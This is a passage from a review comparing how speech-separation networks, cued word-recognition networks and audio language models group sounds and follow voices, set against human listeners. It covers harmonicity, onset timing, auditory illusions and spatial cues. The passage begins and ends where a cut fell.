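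Two talkers have no natural order, so if training fixed in advance which output should match which voice, a perfect separation with the outputs swapped would score very badly. The training procedure therefore scores both ways of pairing outputs with voices and keeps the better score. The score contains no term for pitch, partials or onsets, so a network that uses these cues must have learned to do so because they help recover the waveforms.

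An earlier design treated separation explicitly as grouping. Hershey, Le Roux and colleagues (2015), in *Deep clustering*, divided each mixture into time-frequency points, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for a few hundredths of a second. Their network gave every point i a list of numbers vᵢ, and apart from some weighting, training minimised

sum over all pairs of (vᵢ·vⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

where yᵢⱼ is 1 if the same talker is louder at both points and 0 if not. Points from one talker thus end up with similar lists, and a standard clustering procedure can sort them into groups. The pairwise products recall those of temporal coherence theory, except that training, and not a fixed rule, determines what makes two points alike. Hershey and colleagues compared the task to Gestalt accounts of perception, since people can pick out a new sound without having a name for it. Their network improved mixtures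 of unfamiliar talkers by about 6 dB, and it showed some ability to separate three talkers after training only on pairs.

### Voices of similar pitch

If networks use F0 to separate voices, they should separate them less well when the voices have nearly the same F0. In *Robustness of Speech Separation Models for Similar-pitch Speakers*, Lay, Zaczek and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment with Chimera++, a descendant of deep clustering. Its performance declined steadily as the difference between the talkers' F0s fell below 60 Hz, and it gave almost no improvement when the F0s were nearly equal. Lay and colleagues compared Chimera++ with three other networks, all trained, like Chimera++, on mixtures of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. The table shows how much lower each network's score was when the talkers' F0s were less than 60 Hz apart than when they were further apart.

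| Network | Year | Loss on the training corpus's test mixtures | Loss on a different corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera++ | 2018 | 2.1 dB | 3.7 dB |
| Conv-TasNet | 2018 | 2.8 dB | 4.3 dB |
| SepFormer | 2021 | 0.9 dB | 4.8 dB |
| MossFormer | 2023 | 0.7 dB | 2.5 dB |

The newer networks nearly closed the gap on the kind of recording they were trained on, but not on unfamiliar kinds. The second corpus had only four talkers, so one pair that was hard to separate could account for much of the difference. *Leveraging Spatial Cues from Cochlear Implant Microphones to Efficiently Enhance Speech Separation* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which having the talkers in different directions helped a network more when both were men or both were women.

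People also find similar voices harder to separate, so their behaviour partly matches the networks'. But talkers who differ in pitch usually differ in vocal tract size too, and a network could be using the resulting difference in timbre. To find out whether harmonicity matters, experimenters have to remove it and leave everything else unchanged.

### Removing harmonicity

Parikh, Kavalerov and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonicity Plays a Critical Role in DNN Based Versus in Biologically-Inspired Monaural*, did this with inharmonic speech, using the same formula as the experiments on people. They tested Conv-TasNet and DPT-Net, a network built from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Both had learned from natural speech. On natural mixtures of two talkers, Conv-TasNet achieved an improvement of about 15 dB and DPT-Net about 20 dB. When the partials of both talkers moved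 by up to 3% of F0, each network's improvement fell to 0.7 dB. (The paper's abstract gives the Conv-TasNet figure for mixtures in which one source is jittered, but its results section ties both figures to two inharmonic talkers. Mixtures of one natural and one inharmonic voice also caused severe losses, though smaller ones.)

A jitter of 3% is tiny. With an F0 of 100 Hz, it moves each partial by at most 3 Hz, which is 1.5% of the second partial's frequency and 0.3% of the tenth's. Only the lowest partial could move far enough for practised listeners to hear it separately, judging by the thresholds that Moore and colleagues measured for tones with an F0 of 200 Hz. Parikh and colleagues call the change imperceptible.

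Popham and colleagues' listeners, by contrast, found inharmonic mixtures only about 20% less intelligible overall, even though many of those mixtures had shifts ten times larger. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the listeners reported words while the networks reconstructed waveforms. But the networks' outputs were almost as mixed as their inputs, which is close to total failure by any measure, and the listeners were far from failing that badly.

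Parikh and colleagues used simpler sounds to test what the networks had learned. Conv-TasNet could separate two alternating harmonic tones, with F0s of 110 and 210 Hz, but failed when the researchers jittered the tones' partials by up to 20%. It could also separate speech from a harmonic tone, but failed when they jittered only the tone and left the speech perfectly harmonic.

The network also failed on tones that were in tune but lacked the component at F0 and the next partial. People have no such difficulty, since they can hear the pitch of a voice over a telephone line that removes its lowest partials. In a related test, one sound had components at 200 and 600 Hz and the other at 100, 300 and 500 Hz. Where the two overlapped, the network combined all five components into a single source, apparently because together they resembled a nearly complete series based on 100 Hz. Parikh and colleagues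 call the original sounds inharmonic, but each consists of whole-number multiples of one F0 with some partials missing, as in the previous example.

So Conv-TasNet seems to have learned the pattern of a complete harmonic series rather than the more general relation that lets people work out F0 from whichever partials they can hear. Its training data would explain this. Clean recordings of speech nearly always contain the low partials, so training put little pressure on the network to manage without them. F0 may still be a natural latent of voices, but a learner that always receives the same partials doesn't need to use the fact that other subsets of partials also indicate F0.

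Parikh and colleagues also mention, without giving details, that the networks had trouble with sounds such as "s" and "f", which have no harmonic structure. The training speech was full of such sounds, so unfamiliarity can't explain this, though it might explain the networks' trouble with inharmonic voices.

The results for timing were less clear. Conv-TasNet could generally separate two harmonic tones that started and stopped at the same moment. According to Parikh and colleagues, both people and algorithms based on temporal coherence would group all the partials into one sound. That is too strong as a general claim about people, because McPherson and colleagues' participants often heard two simultaneous notes as two, especially when the interval was dissonant. The network can therefore separate tones without a difference in onset, as listeners sometimes can.

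### Training on inharmonic speech

To test whether the networks fail on inharmonic voices only because their training data contained none, Parikh and colleagues trained a Conv-TasNet entirely on mixtures of talkers with jitter of up to 30%. It improved new mixtures of the same kind by 10.6 dB, compared with about 15 dB for a network trained and tested on natural speech. It did badly on natural speech and on speech with only slight jitter. A network trained on both kinds learned to separate natural voices but still had difficulty with inharmonic ones.

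Their explanation is that there are few harmonic patterns, because F0 determines the frequency of every partial, but too many inharmonic patterns for any training set to cover. The natural abstractions hypothesis gives a similar reason for expecting learners to use F0, which is that this one number takes the place of many.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that the networks can't be trained to separate inharmonic mixtures, but their own figure of 10.6 dB contradicts this. It is well above what deep clustering achieved on natural speech in 2015, so inharmonic speech must retain enough other cues, such as common onset, for a network to separate the mixtures reasonably well. A network trained on natural speech apparently doesn't learn to fall back on these cues, because harmonicity is already enough. The experiments didn't test whether the network trained on inharmonic speech relied on the partials'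 shared movement in frequency, the cue that people seem to ignore.

### Training on more kinds of sound

The strongest evidence that separation networks can learn the cues humans use comes from Li, Chen and Seeber's *Gestalt Principles Emerge When Learning Universal Sound Source Separation* (2022). They trained Conv-TasNet on equal amounts of speech, music and environmental sound, including vehicles, bells and animals, and then tested it on synthetic tones unlike anything in the training set. The network received raw waveforms, so its designers had not built in a model of the human ear.

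In one test, the network had to separate two simultaneous tones of three partials each, the lower with an F0 of 110 Hz. Separation improved as the difference between the F0s grew to about 2 semitones but did not improve steadily beyond that, much as when people identify two simultaneous vowels. It was particularly poor at 7 semitones, a musical fifth. The network put nearly all the energy into one output, and the other contained faint components at multiples of 55 Hz, some of which were not in the input. Both F0s are close to multiples of 55 Hz, so the network had evidently grouped the two tones as one harmonic sound. Listeners in Boston and in Bolivia also tended to fuse fifths.

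However, the network did worse at whole numbers of semitones from 2 to 10, and simple harmonic ratios don't obviously explain all of these dips. Li and colleagues counted each piece of music as one source, even if it contained piano, bass and drums, so training rewarded the network for keeping together notes that Western musicians had tuned to the same scale. The network's apparent sensitivity to harmonicity may therefore come at least partly from the music and from a human decision about what counts as a source.

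Onset differences also helped the network separate tones. When the F0s were 1.6 semitones apart, delaying one tone by 10 or 20 milliseconds made little difference, but separation improved quickly at 30 to 50 milliseconds, which is about where asynchrony starts to affect people. At 7 semitones, the network still merged the tones even when one started as much as 1.5 seconds after the other. In contrast, Darwin and Sutherland's listeners stopped hearing a perfectly tuned partial as part of a vowel when it began just 32 milliseconds early. Li and colleagues describe their network as similar to human hearing because it uses the same cues, but it favors harmonicity over onset when the two conflict, whereas people do the opposite.

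They also report that the network uses common fate. It separated two tones better when one wavered in loudness, most of all at 3 to 4 times a second, roughly the rate of syllables in speech. Wavering in frequency helped too, but that result is harder to interpret. The two F0s were 1.5 semitones apart, and a waver of 5% moves one of them by nearly a semitone in each direction, so the gap regularly became wide enough for separation by F0 alone to work well. The partials also stayed in tune with one another. A network that tracked F0 and ignored coherent movement might therefore have produced the same result. Carlyon made essentially the same objection to the early experiments on people.

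The network agrees better with people on alternating tones. It separated high and low tones when they were far apart in frequency and followed one another quickly, and its boundary between merging and separating them was close to the one van Noorden measured in people. Linking the tones with smooth glides made the network merge them. *Sound Source Separation Mechanisms of Different Deep Networks Explained from the Perspective* (2022) extended the work on frequency and timing to three quite different architectures: Conv-TasNet, DPT-Net and a network with recurrent connections. All three found it harder to separate tones that were close in frequency or time, and all three, like people, could distinguish tones more finely at low frequencies than at high ones. These similarities can't be due to one particular architecture, but they could come from the training, because all three networks learned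 from the same collection of sounds with the same score.

Li and colleagues also gave their network mixtures of inharmonic voices. Resynthesising the speech with its partials still in tune reduced the improvement from 14.5 to 12.5 dB. Jitter of up to 10% reduced it further, to 4.1 dB. With larger jitter it declined more slowly and levelled off beyond 30%, which is about where human intelligibility also levels off. The 4.1 dB improvement is much better than the 0.7 dB that Parikh and colleagues found with a smaller jitter, so broad training may make a network less dependent on harmonicity. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and even the more robust network lost about two-thirds of its improvement in decibels.

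### A hand-built model of human grouping

A network can use a cue without its output matching what people hear. Cusimano and colleagues compared networks directly with human percepts. As an alternative to the networks, they used a generative model that infers the probable causes of a sound.

A scene in the model starts with some number of sources, each of which produces noise, a harmonic sound or a whistle. Every source has its own habits. A hammer makes short events of similar length, for example, while a sparrow's notes are longer and more varied. Each event has a definite start and end, and its loudness and any F0 change smoothly in between. A synthesizer turns the description into sound. The probability of a scene S, given a recording X, is then

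p(S | X) ∝ p(S) · p(X | S)

where p(S) is how likely such a scene is in general, and p(X | S) is how well the cochleagram of the synthesized scene fits that of the recording.

For example, a single harmonic source is a simpler explanation for a sound with a mistuned partial than a harmonic source plus a whistle, but it can't produce a partial that is out of tune. When the mistuning is slight, the single source fits almost as well, so it remains the better explanation. As the mistuning grows, the single source fits worse, until two sources become the better explanation despite the added complexity.

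There are too many possible scenes to try them all, so a neural network first picks out events that might be present. The procedure then moves through the sound in time, and for each of these events it tries adding it to an existing source, starting a new source, or leaving it out. It adjusts the details of each candidate scene to improve the fit and keeps the most probable scenes. To simulate experiments with a fixed choice of answers, Cusimano and colleagues usually supplied the competing scenes themselves and used the model to compare them.

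The model reproduced the general pattern of human responses for all twelve kinds of illusion that Cusimano and colleagues tested, including the continuity illusion, the vowel with an early partial and the switch from one stream to two. However, its mistuning thresholds were higher than those of practised listeners, and it could separate out a partial that switched on and off only when the partial was low in the series. Cusimano and colleagues attribute these differences to the model's coarse cochleagram. They had also dropped Carlyon's inharmonic tones from their original list because the effect seemed too subtle, and grouping by repetition because the model had no way to represent a source that repeats itself. Leaving out grouping by repetition makes the model look closer to human listeners than it is.

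The model also did reasonably well on everyday recordings. Listeners asked which of two sounds had been in a mixture were right about 80% of the time for sources the model had inferred and about 85% of the time for the original recordings. These mixtures contained no speech, which the model is too simple to describe.

Cusimano and colleagues changed the model's assumptions one at a time to find out which mattered. The model matched people less well when they gave every source the same tendencies, and when they swapped its assumptions about the spectra of noises and harmonic sounds. The swap disrupted two illusions in which one sound hides part of another. When they removed the assumption that a source can change abruptly from one event to the next, the model inferred two streams where people hear one. Flattening the distributions of source tendencies, which they had fitted to real recordings,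 did not make the match with people detectably worse (p = 0.30).

The illusions therefore seem to depend less on exact statistics than on the general form of the assumptions, such as events having distinct beginnings and sources differing in the sounds they tend to make. Different learners could share such assumptions even if they had heard rather different sounds. However, people wrote these assumptions into the model, so its success doesn't show that a learner would discover them.

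### Separation networks and the illusions

Cusimano and colleagues then tested six published separation networks. Two were versions of Conv-TasNet trained on pairs of talkers, one of them with background noise. A third was a SepFormer trained on talkers in noise and echo, and a fourth separated songs into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments. The last two were trained on broad collections of sounds, one of them without the correct separate recordings.

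A network can't report how many sounds it hears, so its outputs had to stand in for an answer. For each illusion, Cusimano and colleagues prepared sounds that represented the possible percepts. In the galloping pattern, for instance, two streams meant one sound with the high tones and another with the low ones, while a single stream meant the whole sequence plus silence. They took the network's judgment to be whichever set was closest to its outputs on a cochleagram. From the correlation r between these judgments and human ones, they calculated

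dissimilarity = (1 − r) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the correlation for a system that simply returns the mixture. Zero would be a perfect correlation with people, and the researchers capped the score at 1, so a system could do no worse than one that separated nothing. All six networks were significantly less like people than the generative model. The difference appeared in all three groups of illusions: those in which listeners fill in missing sound, those that involve simultaneous components, and those that involve sequences.

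The first of several objections to the comparison is that the networks were trained to recover physical waveforms, which sometimes differ from what people hear. In the continuity illusion, for example, the correct output has a gap that listeners don't hear. A network trained on pairs of talkers also has little reason to leave one of its outputs silent, as it would need to do to match listeners who hear a single stream. Cusimano and colleagues acknowledge that separation may be the wrong task for explaining perception. But human perception presumably also developed to cope with real sources, and nobody trained the generative model on illusions either. If convergence on human categories depends on having exactly the right task, that limits the natural abstractions hypothesis.

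It is also unfair to expect a network trained only on speech to respond sensibly to beeps. This objection is convincing for the speech and music networks, but less so for the two with broader training. To address it further, Cusimano and colleagues trained another network on about 420 hours of mixtures of whistles, harmonic sounds and noises produced by the generative model. They trained sixteen versions with different settings, but even the one most like people matched them less well than the generative model did. Training on the right kinds of sound was evidently not enough to make this network infer the same sources as people, although a larger network or a better training method might do so.

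The nearest-match scoring is harder to defend completely, because it assigns a network's output to one of the prepared percepts even if the output is a muddle that resembles none of them. As a check, Cusimano and colleagues turned the generative model's own inferences into sound and scored them in the same way, without supplying any competing scenes. The model still outperformed every network. But the comparison is not entirely even, because the generative model's outputs and the prepared percepts are both made from clean synthetic tones and noises, while a network's outputs may carry traces of the other source. Some of the networks' disadvantage could come from these traces rather than from grouping the sounds differently.

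Li and colleagues' results look more favourable to networks partly because their study asked a different question. They measured how well a network recovered two tones they had defined as separate sources, and found that human cues improved its performance. Cusimano and colleagues tested whether the network's answers matched human ones, including where human answers are physically wrong. A network that weights the cues differently from people can pass the first test and fail the second. A biologically inspired model based on temporal coherence, the approach Parikh and colleagues contrast with networks, also failed to account for the illusions Cusimano and colleagues tested it on.

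Most of these networks date from 2018 to 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. Lay and colleagues' results suggest that later designs handle natural voices of similar pitch much better, at least on familiar kinds of recording, but the study didn't include inharmonic speech. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the most recent comparison with human illusions, tested a different type of system, models that take in sound and answer questions in words. Their answers diverged systematically from people's. Several models were more human-like when an illusion also depended on knowledge of language or music, though none matched the whole human pattern. Their training on a great deal of human speech and text may explain why they come closest to people where such knowledge helps. Changing the training task may be more promising, since Griffith and colleagues'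 human-like network learned to recognise words without having to reconstruct a waveform.

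## Do networks trained to recognise speech among other sounds listen as people do?

The most thoroughly tested networks mostly behave as human listeners do. The networks that Griffith and colleagues trained to follow one talker perform poorly on much the same mixtures as people, perform fairly well with inharmonic voices, and sometimes report a word from the wrong talker. But part of this resemblance depends on a mechanism that the researchers borrowed from neuroscience and built into the networks. Large audio language models, which answer questions about a recording in words, resemble human listeners less, although some of the difference may come from how researchers tested them.

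### Following one voice

A recognition network that receives two talkers at once can't determine whose words to report without a cue. Earlier networks matched people at recognising speech in noise, but had no input for specifying which talker mattered. Griffith and colleagues cued their network with two seconds of one person speaking alone. The network then received a two-second mixture in which the same person said something else, and had to identify which of 800 words that person was saying at the midpoint.

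The network trained on nearly four million such trials and was rewarded only for the correct word. Each mixture contained between one and six competing sounds, either other talkers or everyday noises, in one of 1,800 simulated rooms with echoes. In half the scenes, the researchers put all the sounds in the same place so that the network couldn't solve the task by location alone. They also filtered either the cue or the target in half the trials, to stop the network from matching recording conditions instead of voices.

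The network receives sound through a fixed simulation of two human ears, each with 40 filters that preserve the timing of the wave up to about 4,000 Hz. The researchers trained ten architectures, which differ in the number of stages and the size of their learned filters, and averaged the results. They chose these ten from thirteen based on performance on the task. All thirteen came from earlier networks that had succeeded at recognising words or locating sounds.

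The cue takes effect by changing how much each feature of the mixture counts. The network first processes the cue alone and averages each feature's activity over time, which gives a number m for every feature at every stage. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts m into a gain:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + e^(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

When the mixture arrives, the network multiplies each feature's activity by its gain before passing it to the next stage. Training sets θ₁ (the lowest possible gain), θ₂ (the steepness of the curve) and θ₃ (its midpoint) separately for each stage, along with the features. If θ₁ is 0.1, θ₂ is 10 and θ₃ is 0.5, a feature that was strong in the cue (m = 0.8) gets a gain of 0.96, and a weak one (m = 0.2) gets 0.14. If the two are equally active in the mixture, the activity passed on from the first is nearly seven times that from the second.

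The idea comes from recordings of neurons. *Solving the cocktail party problem with a design inspired by the brain* (Hess, 2026) describes experiments from the 1990s in which a monkey's neurons responded more strongly when the monkey attended to the feature they were tuned to, and less when it attended to something else. In MIT News' *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”*, Griffith gives the example of a low-pitched cue, which raises the gain on units that represent low pitch and lowers it on those that represent high pitch. With the formula above and θ₁ between 0 and 1, no gain exceeds 1, so features in the cue are boosted only relative to other features. The network reduces its response to features the cue lacked, and the next stage then rescales the total.

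This differs from grouping in Bregman's sense because a gain lets a feature through regardless of which voice it comes from, and nothing in the design assigns components to sources. The gain also stays fixed for the whole mixture, whereas people probably refine their idea of a voice as they listen. Hess also points out that listeners in a restaurant don't always get a clean preview of the voice they want to follow.

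### Similar voices

Griffith and colleagues compared the networks with 195 online listeners, who did the same task with the same list of 800 words. The competing sound was one of nine kinds, including a single talker, babble, music and steady noise, at five loudness levels relative to the target. The networks came close to human performance overall, and their performance varied with the kind and loudness of the competing sound as people's did.

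With one competing talker, people and networks both did better when the two talkers differed in sex, and when the competitor spoke Mandarin instead of English. The listeners were native English speakers and the networks had learned only from English speech, so the language effect may reflect their shared experience with English rather than a general property of sound.

Both also made the same kind of mistake, reporting a word that the competing talker had said. These confusions were rare but became more common when the target was quieter or the talkers were of the same sex. People made slightly more of them, perhaps because their attention lapses, unlike a network's. Griffith and colleagues conclude that some human confusions are inevitable given how similar voices are.

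Confusions between similar voices may not be inevitable, since the newest separation networks perform less than a decibel worse when talkers have similar pitch, at least on familiar kinds of recording. The sound must therefore contain enough information to separate many similar voices. The confusions are good evidence that a listener who selects by voice features will sometimes choose the wrong voice, but a different strategy might avoid some of these errors.

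### Inharmonic and whispered voices

In the experiment on harmonicity, 90 people heard cues and mixtures in which the voices were all harmonic, all inharmonic or all whispered. The inharmonic versions shifted each partial above the first by up to 30% of F0, the amount at which intelligibility had stopped falling for Popham and colleagues' listeners. Within a trial, the cue, target and competitor had the same pattern of shifts, so the pattern couldn't help distinguish the talkers.

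Like human listeners, the networks were somewhat worse at recognising inharmonic speech and much worse at recognising whispered speech, and both losses were far larger when a second talker was present. With a competing talker, the standardised size of the loss across the ten architectures was 1.8 for inharmonic speech and 4.8 for whispered speech. The networks had not been trained on inharmonic or whispered resynthesised speech.

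By contrast, the separation networks that Parikh and colleagues tested lost nearly all their benefit when partials moved by just 3% of F0. The two kinds of network differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to a single cause.

The networks' different tasks are an obvious possible explanation. Inharmonic speech keeps the resonances that distinguish one word from another, and a recognition network needs only enough of them to choose among 800 words. A separation network has to divide the energy between sources at every moment, and every error affects its score. Scoring its outputs by how many words a recogniser could identify from them would make the comparison fairer, though outputs hardly better than the mixture are unlikely to score well.

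The simulated ear could also matter. The exact position of a high partial makes less difference when it shares one of the ear's filters with other partials, whereas Conv-TasNet learns its own filters and can specialise in the fine detail of a perfect harmonic series. However, the simulated ear preserves timing precisely enough to retain plenty of harmonic information. *Machine learning models of hearing demonstrate the limits of attentional selection* can isolate the ear's contribution because it trains cued networks of the same general kind on input from a normal cochlea, one that preserves timing only up to 50 Hz, or a simulated cochlear implant.

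Some direct evidence supports varied training as an explanation. Li and colleagues' Conv-TasNet coped better with inharmonic voices when it was trained broadly than when it was trained on speech. It still lost most of its improvement on these voices, so variety is probably not the whole explanation. Griffith and colleagues also varied their training, with noise, echoes and up to six competitors, which should make a network less likely to rely on a single cue.

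Finally, the cue is an example of the altered voice, so a cued network already has a record of that voice's features, while a separation network has to find both voices in the mixture. The cue also makes the result harder to interpret, because pitch helps distinguish talkers, and disrupting it could make a voice harder to select without affecting how partials group. None of the experiments mistuned a single partial or delayed its onset, so it is still unclear whether these networks have anything like the 2% threshold for hearing a partial separately.

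### Voices from different places

People follow a voice more easily when competing voices come from elsewhere. An earlier experiment measured this benefit in 18 listeners by placing one competitor on each side of the target, up to 40 degrees away, so that neither ear gained a better ratio of target to competitor. Griffith and colleagues' networks benefited from the separation about as much as those listeners did. The networks were not instructed to use location, but their training made it useful because the cue always came from the same place as the target.

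The benefit also occurs when the separation is an illusion. Suppose a target and competitor come from the same loudspeaker, and a second copy of the competitor plays from another loudspeaker, starting 4 milliseconds earlier. Listeners hear the competitor as coming only from the second loudspeaker, and they recognise more of the target's words even though there is more competing sound. The networks improved too. In a room, direct sound arrives before its echoes, so the first arrival is a good guide to where a source is. Localisation networks trained without echoes don't show this reliance on the first arrival.

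Testing every combination of locations on people would take far too long, so Griffith and colleagues tested them all on a network, looked for patterns in the results, and then tested two of those patterns on people. First, moving a competitor sideways helped the network much more than moving it up or down. In 33 listeners surrounded by loudspeakers, shifts of 10 or 60 degrees produced the same difference. Second, a small sideways shift helped when the target was straight ahead, but a target at 90 degrees to the side needed a much larger one. Another 28 listeners showed the same pattern.

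These predictions are stronger evidence of agreement than a match with known results, because nobody could have adjusted the networks to fit them. But they don't necessarily show that networks and people listen in the same way. The researchers calculated the sound reaching each ear using measurements from a mannequin with a human-shaped head. When they compared the resulting cochleagrams directly, the cues to height largely disappeared once a second talker was present, and the cues to sideways position changed fastest near the midline. Much of both patterns could therefore come from the shape of the human head, which would affect the input to any learner.

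People began these two experiments at about the networks' level and finished above it, perhaps because they adapted to the room. The networks couldn't adapt in this way because their weights stayed fixed after training.

### Where in the network selection happens

Griffith and colleagues looked for the stage at which a network's activity for a mixture of two voices reflects the target more than the competitor. For 1,000 pairs of talkers, they gave each network the target alone, the competitor alone and the mixture, always with the target's cue. At every stage, they measured how closely the activity for the mixture correlated with the activity for each voice alone.

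In early stages, the mixture resembled the two voices about equally. It became clearly more like the target only in late stages, in all ten architectures. Networks with random weights showed no such change, though a modest difference appeared when the talkers were 90 degrees apart, probably because each ear then received one voice more strongly than the other.

In a second analysis, the researchers examined what the features respond to. They played the best-performing network 5,000 excerpts of speech from seven locations and calculated how much of the variation in each unit's response the talker, location, pitch or word explained. Talker and location both explained a good deal in early stages, but location explained less in later stages while talker remained important. Word identity explained little at first and more towards the end, and average pitch had some influence throughout. The features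 that identify the target are therefore available before the stages where the target dominates, as they must be if the gains are to use them.

Recordings from people show a similar order, with attention enhancing a voice mainly beyond the primary auditory cortex. Griffith and colleagues suggest that the brain selects late because late selection works best for recognising words. Accumulation may also contribute, because if every stage weakens the competitor slightly, the effect will be largest at the end even if the late stages work no differently from the early ones. The random networks rule out the architecture alone as the explanation, but not a gradual build-up of learned gains.

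The design also provides some evidence that the network uses the voice features it encodes. The cue can affect the answer only through the gains, so features of the cued voice must causally determine which talker the network reports, which a probe could not establish. The design doesn't show which features these are, in particular whether the network uses F0 as a separate variable or a mixture of pitch, timbre and accent.

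### Is the task enough?

Griffith and colleagues tested how much the built-in gains mattered by training four other designs on the same task. One received the cue and the mixture side by side as ordinary input, without gains, so it had to learn how to use the cue. It had 69 million adjustable numbers, compared with 62.6 million in the gain network it was based on. The other three kept the gains but moved or restricted them. The table compares each design with people across 200 conditions, counting both correct words and confusions. The error is the root-mean-square difference between human and network proportions, so 0.1 means a typical difference of about 10 percentage points.

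| Design | Error relative to people | Share of human variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gains at every stage (average of ten architectures) | 0.094 | 95% |
| Gains on the cochleagram only | 0.134 | 92% |
| No built-in gains | 0.164 | 86% |
| Gains after rescaling instead of before | 0.172 | 87% |
| Gains at the last stage only | 0.219 | 45% |

All ten gain networks were closer to people than any of the alternatives. The network with gains only at the last stage got no benefit from separating the talkers in space, probably because information about location has faded by then.

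The task alone therefore did not produce the full resemblance, at least at this network size and with this much training. It did produce much of the resemblance, since the network without gains still explained 86% of the variation. That figure somewhat overstates the resemblance, because the conditions range from clear speech to faint speech among other talkers, and any reasonable recogniser would do better on the first than on the second.

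The alternative designs tended to do worse at the task, especially with a single competing talker, so they may be less like people simply because they make more errors. Griffith and colleagues think that a large enough network without gains, trained on enough data, would probably match the others. If so, the gains make it easier to reach a solution that other learners would also reach, which would fit the natural abstractions hypothesis. But a larger network could also surpass human performance and become less like people again.

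### Audio language models with two talkers

Audio language models show how a larger and more general learner might differ. Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, mixed pairs of stories of about three minutes, one read by a man and one by a woman. They told listeners and models which story to follow, then asked ten multiple-choice questions about each. The listeners were 20 native speakers of Hindi and 20 of Kannada, who also did the task in English. These are the percentages of correct answers in Hindi, where guessing would give 25%.

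| Listener or model | One story alone | Story to follow | Story to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0 | 91.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 97.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite | 94.0 | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96.0 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 91.0 | 75.5 | 72.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 69.0 | 34.5 | 31.5 |

People answered far more questions correctly about the story they followed than about the other, while most of the models did almost as well on the story they were supposed to ignore. In their native languages, people followed the chosen story better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. In English, their second language, the Gemini and GPT-4o models beat them on both stories. With three simultaneous talkers, the models' scores fell further but still differed little between the stories.

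Kankanala and colleagues describe this as a lack of selectivity combined with superhuman ability. The comparison is not quite fair to the listeners, who had to answer from memory after three minutes of speech, while a model can use the whole recording as it answers. The models were also asked about both stories, so answering every question may have been a reasonable and helpful response. Their small gap doesn't establish that they can't follow one voice or that they group sounds differently from people.

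*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can tell which voice said which words. It gave 20 speech language models questions about recordings of meetings, broadcasts and conversations with about four speakers each. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly matched a written sentence to one of five voices 94% of the time. GPT-4o Audio scored 60% and the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni 45%. Many of the smaller open models, such as Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio, were near or below the 20% expected from guessing. Six leading models all did worse when the relevant speech overlapped.

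The researchers also made pairs of recordings with identical words, but changed the voice of one sentence in one version so that the correct answer was different. When asked which two remarks came from the same person, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the questions correctly, but it was right on both versions in only 48% of the pairs. It had apparently often relied on what a speaker was likely to say. The replacement voices were synthetic, which may have made them harder to match, but human checkers had confirmed that each sounded like the intended speaker.

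Training can correct much of this. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on recordings with swapped voices, and its score on the same pairs rose from 9% to 71%. So a model may make little use of a voice until its training includes cases where the words alone aren't enough, much as Conv-TasNet came to depend on complete harmonic series.

Some of these models don't seem to have learned from sound how to keep track of speakers. *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and Ultravox on audio of six people speaking in turn. It used only written versions of the task to select attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which earlier material it draws on. Manipulating the same heads in the audio models directed their answers to a chosen speaker on 81% to 95% of trials, compared with 12.5% to 45% for random heads. If these models share the category "speaker" with people,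 they may have learned much of it from text that people wrote.

### Audio language models and illusions

*Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* compared ten models with 20 listeners who have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference. Its ten illusions include the continuity illusion and the missing fundamental, in which people hear a pitch at the fundamental frequency (F0) even though the sound has no component at that frequency. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio-Instruct, Fun-Audio-Chat, Voxtral-Mini, MuLLaMa, Pengi, GLM-4-Voice, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct.

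The main score subtracts the share of answers that match the physical sound from the share that match what most people hear. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.48 on illusions that arise from basic acoustics or the ear, so it usually described the sound as it physically was. It scored +0.39 on illusions that also involve knowledge of speech or music. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest average, 0.46. People score 1 by definition because the benchmark includes only sounds that produced the intended illusion in the listeners, so the scale doesn't capture how much people normally vary.

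A model can score well without being subject to the illusion. Always giving the most common illusion-consistent answer would earn 0.80, more than any model achieved. The benchmark therefore includes similar sounds without an illusion, where this strategy fails. Audio Flamingo 3 and MuLLaMa, the two models with human-like scores on the acoustic illusions, did worse than chance on the controls for those illusions.

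Rewording the question also lowered Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's average score from −0.30 to −0.90, a larger change than most of the differences between models. In the mistuning experiments, listeners' reports depended on the question too, but each question had a stable threshold. With audio language models, it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether rewording changes what the model extracts from the sound or only how it responds.

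## What do audio networks represent at different depths?

In networks that process sound, fundamental frequency (F0) and loudness tend to be easiest to decode from early stages, speech sounds from middle or later stages, and words from late stages, where much of the acoustic detail has become hard to recover. This order roughly matches the order of regions in human auditory cortex. Researchers have mostly looked for pitch and onsets, but a network can represent both without representing which sound components belong together.

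### Probes, regressions and interventions

Probes show what information a stage contains, and interventions, which change the stage's activity, show whether the network uses that information. Regression tests how well a stage's activity predicts brain responses to the same sounds. A good prediction shows that the two vary together, but not that the network uses the information they share.

The regressions mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers play the same n sounds to people and to a network. They put the network's activity in a matrix X, with a row for each sound and a column for each unit, and one voxel's responses in a list y. The weights for predicting the voxel are then

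w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a stage with thousands of units could fit a hundred sounds perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore calculate the weights from half the sounds and test them on the other half.

Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly. To allow for this, researchers divide by the reliability of the measurements:

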